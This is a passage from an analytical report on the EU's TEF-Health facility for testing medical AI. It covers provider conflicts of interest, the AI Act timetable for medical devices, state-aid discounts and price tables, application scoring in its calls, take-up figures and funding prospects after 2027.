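HCL recommends design changes to makers of surgical robots and also runs their final usability tests. LNE advised Median Technologies on its quality management system and later evaluated its AI. Getting advice and testing from the same provider is convenient for customers, but a provider that has recommended a change has an interest in finding that the change worked, and may also hope for more business from the same customer.

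CoordinaTEF acknowledges part of the problem when it says that a credible summative study calls for independence from the development team. It doesn't say whether KERANOVA had also used HCL's formative service. The safeguards it describes are the fixed protocol, the acceptance criteria set in advance and the video recordings that let someone else review the sessions. These make it harder to adjust the results afterwards, but they don't stop a provider from testing a product it helped to design.

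TEF-Health has an advisory board of independent experts, including specialists in patients' perspectives and device regulation. Its description of the board doesn't include a rule on conflicts of interest between advice and testing. A cautious customer can avoid such a conflict by buying advice from one partner and the final test from another.

The main safeguard is the notified body, which is outside the network. The MDR bars it from consulting for the manufacturers it assesses. But this separation isn't always complete, since GMED, the notified body for Median's eyonis LCS, is a subsidiary of LNE. The MDR requires notified bodies to make sure that their owners' activities don't affect their impartiality, and there is no published sign that GMED failed to do this. Still, companies that use both GMED and LNE have reason to ask how the two keep their work apart.

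### Agile certification and the AI Act timetable

The agile certification that Schlesinger proposed would involve certifiers during development, which makes it even more important to separate advice from assessment. In July 2026, the pilots planned for 2026 and 2027 appeared only on TEF-Health's roadmap, with no company, product or result attached. CardioAI is not an example of agile certification, because IPN's work there responded to objections the notified body had already raised.

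An amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 gives companies an extra year, until 2 August 2028, to prepare for the duties for high-risk AI in medical devices. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act alongside product rules such as the MDR |
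| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where it will limit AI Act duties that duplicate those rules |
| Late January 2028 | End of the 18 months in which notified bodies for medical devices can, under certain conditions, also assess high-risk AI |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |

Notified bodies will therefore need a designation under the AI Act itself about six months before the duties begin. If too few apply in time, manufacturers could face a queue.

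Most medical AI will have to meet these duties, but certain class I devices may not count as high-risk, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing. CardioAI and eyonis LCS are in higher classes, but they may be exempt as existing products. A manufacturer can keep selling a model it put on the market before the deadline without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The exemption may not last long for AI software, because companies often retrain it.

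The amendment also affects what TEF-Health's partners can offer. Companies will be able to test high-risk medical AI in real-world conditions under the AI Act, with safeguards, although the MDR's rules on clinical investigations still apply. They can also build the AI Act's quality management requirements into their existing quality system for medical devices, so one consultancy project could cover both sets of requirements.

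The timetable could change again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical devices and limiting how far the AI Act applies to them. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, but the warning is relevant to products like CardioAI, where a notified body found gaps that the manufacturer had to fix. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text, companies should plan for August 2028.

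## 2025–2026: prices, eligibility and take-up

Eligible SMEs get a discount on tests they order from TEF-Health partners. Larger companies and SMEs from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) pay the full list price. Prices differ because of the EU's rules on state aid, which is public support that gives some companies an advantage over their competitors.

### Why small companies pay less

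The EU and national governments cover part of the cost of running the services. Under the Commission guidance that TEF-Health reproduces, providers have to pass this support on to SMEs. The partners in each country draw up a price list, which reflects local costs and sets the official value of each service. The state aid an SME receives is the difference between the list price and the price it pays, so an SME that gets a €5,000 service for free receives €5,000 in state aid.

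Most state aid needs the Commission's approval in advance. TEF-Health relies on two exceptions:

- The de minimis rules allow small amounts of aid, up to €300,000 per company over three years. De minimis aid from other public programmes in the same country counts towards the ceiling.
- The General Block Exemption Regulation (GBER) exempts certain kinds of aid, including innovation support for SMEs. TEF-Health's Portuguese partners apply a ceiling of €220,000 over three years under this regulation.

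The Commission originally expected SMEs to use the facilities without paying. When the four facilities announced in March 2024 that they were open, TEF-Health's coordinator, Petra Ritter, promised services "at reduced costs or even for free", according to xTEF. Since then, discounts have been more common than free services.

### Full and reduced prices

The Belgian node's May 2026 brochure is the best guide to the size of the discounts because it lists both the full and discounted prices, with units.

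| Provider and service | Full price | Reduced price | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETIC, all services | €1,144 a day | €858 a day | 25% |
| Multitel, AI performance evaluation | €1,000–1,300 a day | €700–1,000 a day | 23–30% |
| Multitel, electromagnetic tests | €1,400–2,000 a day | €1,100–1,700 a day | 15–21% |
| HUmani, biostatistics | €265 an hour | €202 an hour | 24% |
| VITO, AI evaluation | €175 an hour | €0–100 an hour | 43–100% |

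Ten days of work at CETIC cost a larger company €11,440 and an eligible SME €8,580. The €2,860 difference uses about 1% of the SME's €300,000 de minimis ceiling. The SME could buy more than 1,000 days before reaching the ceiling, so it matters mainly to companies that have already received a lot of aid from elsewhere.

In Call #2, its main call for discount applications, TEF-Health lists CETIC's services at €858 without giving a unit. This is CETIC's reduced daily rate in the brochure. The prices for Multitel and HUmani also match their reduced rates, so the whole list probably shows discounted prices.

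LNE charges €6,000–12,000 to test a company's AI on a dataset, and the Lyon hospitals charge €22,000–44,000 to run a summative usability test with surgeons. A company that buys both would pay €28,000–56,000, almost four-fifths of it for the usability test. If these prices already include a 25% discount like CETIC's, the company would also use €9,300–18,700 of its ceiling. It would still have to pay its own travel costs and the notified body's fees.

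Prices vary between providers, so it may be worth asking for a second quote. Grenoble's university hospital lists summative evaluations at €5,000–25,000, while CEED, a Charité subsidiary, lists them at €9,000–90,000. The hospital in Porto lists summative testing at €0–52, which only makes sense as an hourly rate.

Some entries are of little use for planning a budget, and the provider's quote sets the actual price. CEED's "Clinical Data Support" costs from €4,500 to €900,000. Those figures are 90% of €5,000 and €1 million, which suggests a 10% discount, though TEF-Health doesn't state one. CETIC's computer model of a sterilisation department costs €858 a day in the brochure but €40,000 in Call #2, presumably for a whole project. Grenoble's price range for data management is listed in reverse order, from €4,000 to €1,100.

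### How Call #2 selects companies

Call #2 covered 270 discounted services in June 2026, according to TEF-Health's *Call #2*. It stays open until the providers run out of capacity, and until 31 December 2027 at the latest. An applicant must meet four conditions:

- It is an SME under the EU definition.
- It is established in the EU or EEA, and nobody outside the area owns shares in it.
- It has not received more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three financial years.
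- Its product is at TRL 6 or higher, by the company's own assessment.

The ownership rule could exclude many start-ups. Read literally, it disqualifies a company if even one American or British investor holds a small stake. TEF-Health's online checklist, *Eligibility declarations*, is stricter. It allows only "legal persons" incorporated in the EU to hold shares, which would rule out a company whose founder owns shares personally. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a company with foreign or individual shareholders should ask before it prepares an application.

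A company that has already received €295,000 in de minimis aid still meets the aid condition, but it can receive only €5,000 more in discounts.

Experts then score the application from 1 to 7 on six criteria, excluding 4 so that they can't choose the midpoint. TEF-Health expects the evaluation to take 45 working days, or about nine weeks. The table shows how the score is calculated for an invented company with software that detects eye disease.

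| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and a feasible timeline | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Unmet medical need | 10% | 7 | 0.70 |
| Soundness of the technology | 15% | 6 | 0.90 |
| Match with services in the catalogue | 25% | 7 | 1.75 |
| Potential to raise the TRL | 20% | 6 | 1.20 |
| Budget and financial record | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 100% | | 6.05 |

The fourth and fifth criteria, which measure the company's fit with TEF-Health, make up 45% of the score. If the experts gave the company 3 instead of 7 for medical need, its total would fall to 5.65. The same drop for its match with the catalogue would lower the total to 5.05. The weights make sense for a network that wants to fill its laboratories with suitable projects, but a product for a neglected disease gains few points for the importance of the disease.

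Eligible applications don't have to reach a minimum score. Providers see each one with its score and choose which companies to offer a quote. A company with a high score may get no contract if no provider has time for it, and a laboratory may choose a lower-scoring company that needs exactly what it offers. TEF-Health doesn't say how much weight providers should give the score.

Some companies may be able to skip part of this process. Ritter's slides for the European Commission webinar in July 2026 show applicants choosing between "Fast Track or Subsidized" before matchmaking. The slides don't explain the fast track, but the wording suggests it is for customers who pay full price.

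### The Portuguese and French calls

Two other calls, both now closed, worked differently. The Portuguese partners opened one in February 2024 and closed it by May 2026. The Health Data Hub in France opened the other in January 2026.

| | Call #2 | Portuguese call | Health Data Hub call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum TRL | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| SMEs eligible for aid | EU and EEA | Portugal only | EU and EEA |
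| Price with aid | Reduced | Reduced | €0 |
| Selection | Providers choose | Pass mark of 5.0 out of 7 | Jury ranks, management decides |
| Latest closing date | 31 December 2027 | 29 May 2026 | 30 May 2026 |

The Portuguese call used the same six criteria and weights as Call #2, but the experts could give only 1 or 7 for the product's potential to raise its TRL, and they considered only the six months after the service, according to TEF-Health. To pass, a company needed an average of 4.5 on the other criteria if it got a 7, or 6 if it got a 1, so this judgement could easily decide the result. The invented eye company would have passed either way, with a total of 6.25 if it got a 7 or 5.05 if it got a 1.

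Companies from other countries could apply to the Portuguese call but had to pay full price, probably because the discounts depended on national recovery funds.

Portugal's recovery plan set aside €2.84 million for TEF-Health. By 7 August 2026, more than two months after the project's expected end date, it had paid out €718,420, or 25%, according to the Portuguese government's transparency portal. The partners may have spent less than planned, or the payments may have come late. The call allowed for up to 100 products, but neither source gives the number selected.

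The French call was more generous but narrower. Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026) offers SMEs the Hub's services for free, including three years of computing resources and optional data analysis. The deadline was originally 30 April, but TEF-Health later gave it as 30 May.

The full value of a free service counts as aid, so it still counts towards a company's de minimis ceiling. The company may also have to pay database fees. The Health Data Hub says that applicants don't have to contribute any money, but also that it covers these fees only partly, depending on the database. A company should find out whether it would owe any fees before it plans a project around a particular registry.

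The jury used 13 criteria. Catalogue match and TRL potential together counted for 20%, less than half their weight in Call #2. Criteria such as patient involvement, accessibility and ethics counted for another 15%. Team expertise and project maturity, including previous experience of reusing health data, counted for 25%. This weighting makes sense for complicated data projects, but it puts first-time users, who probably need the help most, at a disadvantage.

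### Take-up by August 2026

The latest figures are TEF-Health's own and date from August 2026. By then, 100 organisations had received or ordered services under 158 contracts. Of the 98 organisations whose size TEF-Health had recorded, 95% were SMEs. In 23 of the contracts (15%), the provider and the customer were in different countries.

These numbers measure demand better than results. TEF-Health lists the 158 contracts under "What it has delivered", but it counts a service as soon as both sides have signed, so some of the work may not have started. It also reports that 73 organisations had asked for support, fewer than the 100 it had served. The two counts probably come from different records, but TEF-Health doesn't explain the difference.

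The catalogue looks large next to this demand. If each contract covered one service, at least 188 of the 346 public services in August had never had a customer. The low share of cross-border contracts is also disappointing, since one of the main advantages of a European network is that a company can use a laboratory or dataset its own country lacks. Companies may prefer a nearby hospital whose staff speak their language, and the Portuguese discount rule gave foreign companies less reason to look in Portugal.

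If TEF-Health spends its €60 million budget evenly over five years, it had spent roughly €44 million by the end of August 2026, or about €280,000 per contract. Most of the services in Call #2 cost far less than that. The comparison is harsh because the budget also pays for equipment, datasets and an online platform that future customers can use, but bringing down the spending per contract depends on finding more of those customers.

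The number of services is also a poor measure of how much AI testing the network can do, because the catalogue includes a lot of general laboratory work. In Call #2, Karolinska Institutet offers DNA sequencing at €550–1,240 per sample, gene editing from €200 per project, and brain and body scans of people and animals. Comenius University in Bratislava offers chemical analysis by nuclear magnetic resonance from €68. A company might use sequencing to create data for its model, but the service would be just as useful to a biology laboratory that doesn't use AI.

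The only figure about results is an average gain of 0.9 TRL per service. It sounds like almost a full step towards the market, but there are several reasons for caution:

- TEF-Health doesn't say who rated the products. In the calls, companies declare their own starting level. When a service ends, the provider and the customer each fill in an evaluation form, and both may want to report progress.
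- There is no comparison group. A company that spends a year developing its product would probably move up the scale without TEF-Health too.
- The calls favour products that experts expect to move up, so a high average partly reflects the choice of customers.
- An average treats all steps as equal, although going from a prototype in a hospital to an approved product can take far more work than the step before.

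Eligible applicants who didn't find a provider could serve as a rough comparison group. TEF-Health has their applications and scores, so it could compare how many of them later obtained a CE marking with how many customers with similar scores did. Providers may have picked the stronger companies, which would still distort the result, but a count of CE markings would be much harder to inflate than a TRL.

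### Outside evaluations

No outside body appears to have published an evaluation of TEF-Health alone. The closest is a report on the EU's AI policy by the European Court of Auditors (2024), the body that checks EU spending. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, the auditors found that the EU didn't systematically monitor the results of the AI projects it funded, and that AI infrastructure such as testing facilities had been slow to start.

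In its reply, the European Commission (2024) described the infrastructure as "fully operational as of March 2024". TEF-Health was taking applications by then, but its searchable catalogue was not available to companies until April 2025. The audit was too early to show what customers gained from the services.

The Commission also reviews the project, and suggested in its guidance that it would do so roughly every 18 months. TEF-Health sends the Commission summaries of the services delivered. If TEF-Health or the Commission published the reviews and the customers' evaluation forms, readers could answer some of the questions that they can't answer from the public figures.

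### Funding after 2027

According to Ritter's slides from July 2026, the facility is "to continue past 2027", when its EU funding ends, and TEF-Health's roadmap includes plans for operations across Europe from 2028. Neither source names a funder. The four facilities put their long-term future on the agenda of a meeting in Brussels on 18 November 2026, according to CoordinaTEF's *xTEF "From Testing to Market*. The meeting followed a summit on the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, which aims to speed up the use of AI in European industry. CoordinaTEF's *Europe’s AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month*, published in October, bases the case for the facilities on that strategy but mentions no new money for them.

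The Commission required every consortium to plan for the end of EU funding, and its guidance allows free services only during the project. Sales to larger companies are unlikely to replace that funding soon, since only about five of the 98 customers of known size were not SMEs. Without new public money, SMEs would lose their discounts. CETIC's daily price would rise by a third, from €858 to €1,144, and VITO's AI evaluation could go from free to €175 an hour. A small company that can choose when to test therefore has a good reason to sign a contract before the end of 2027.
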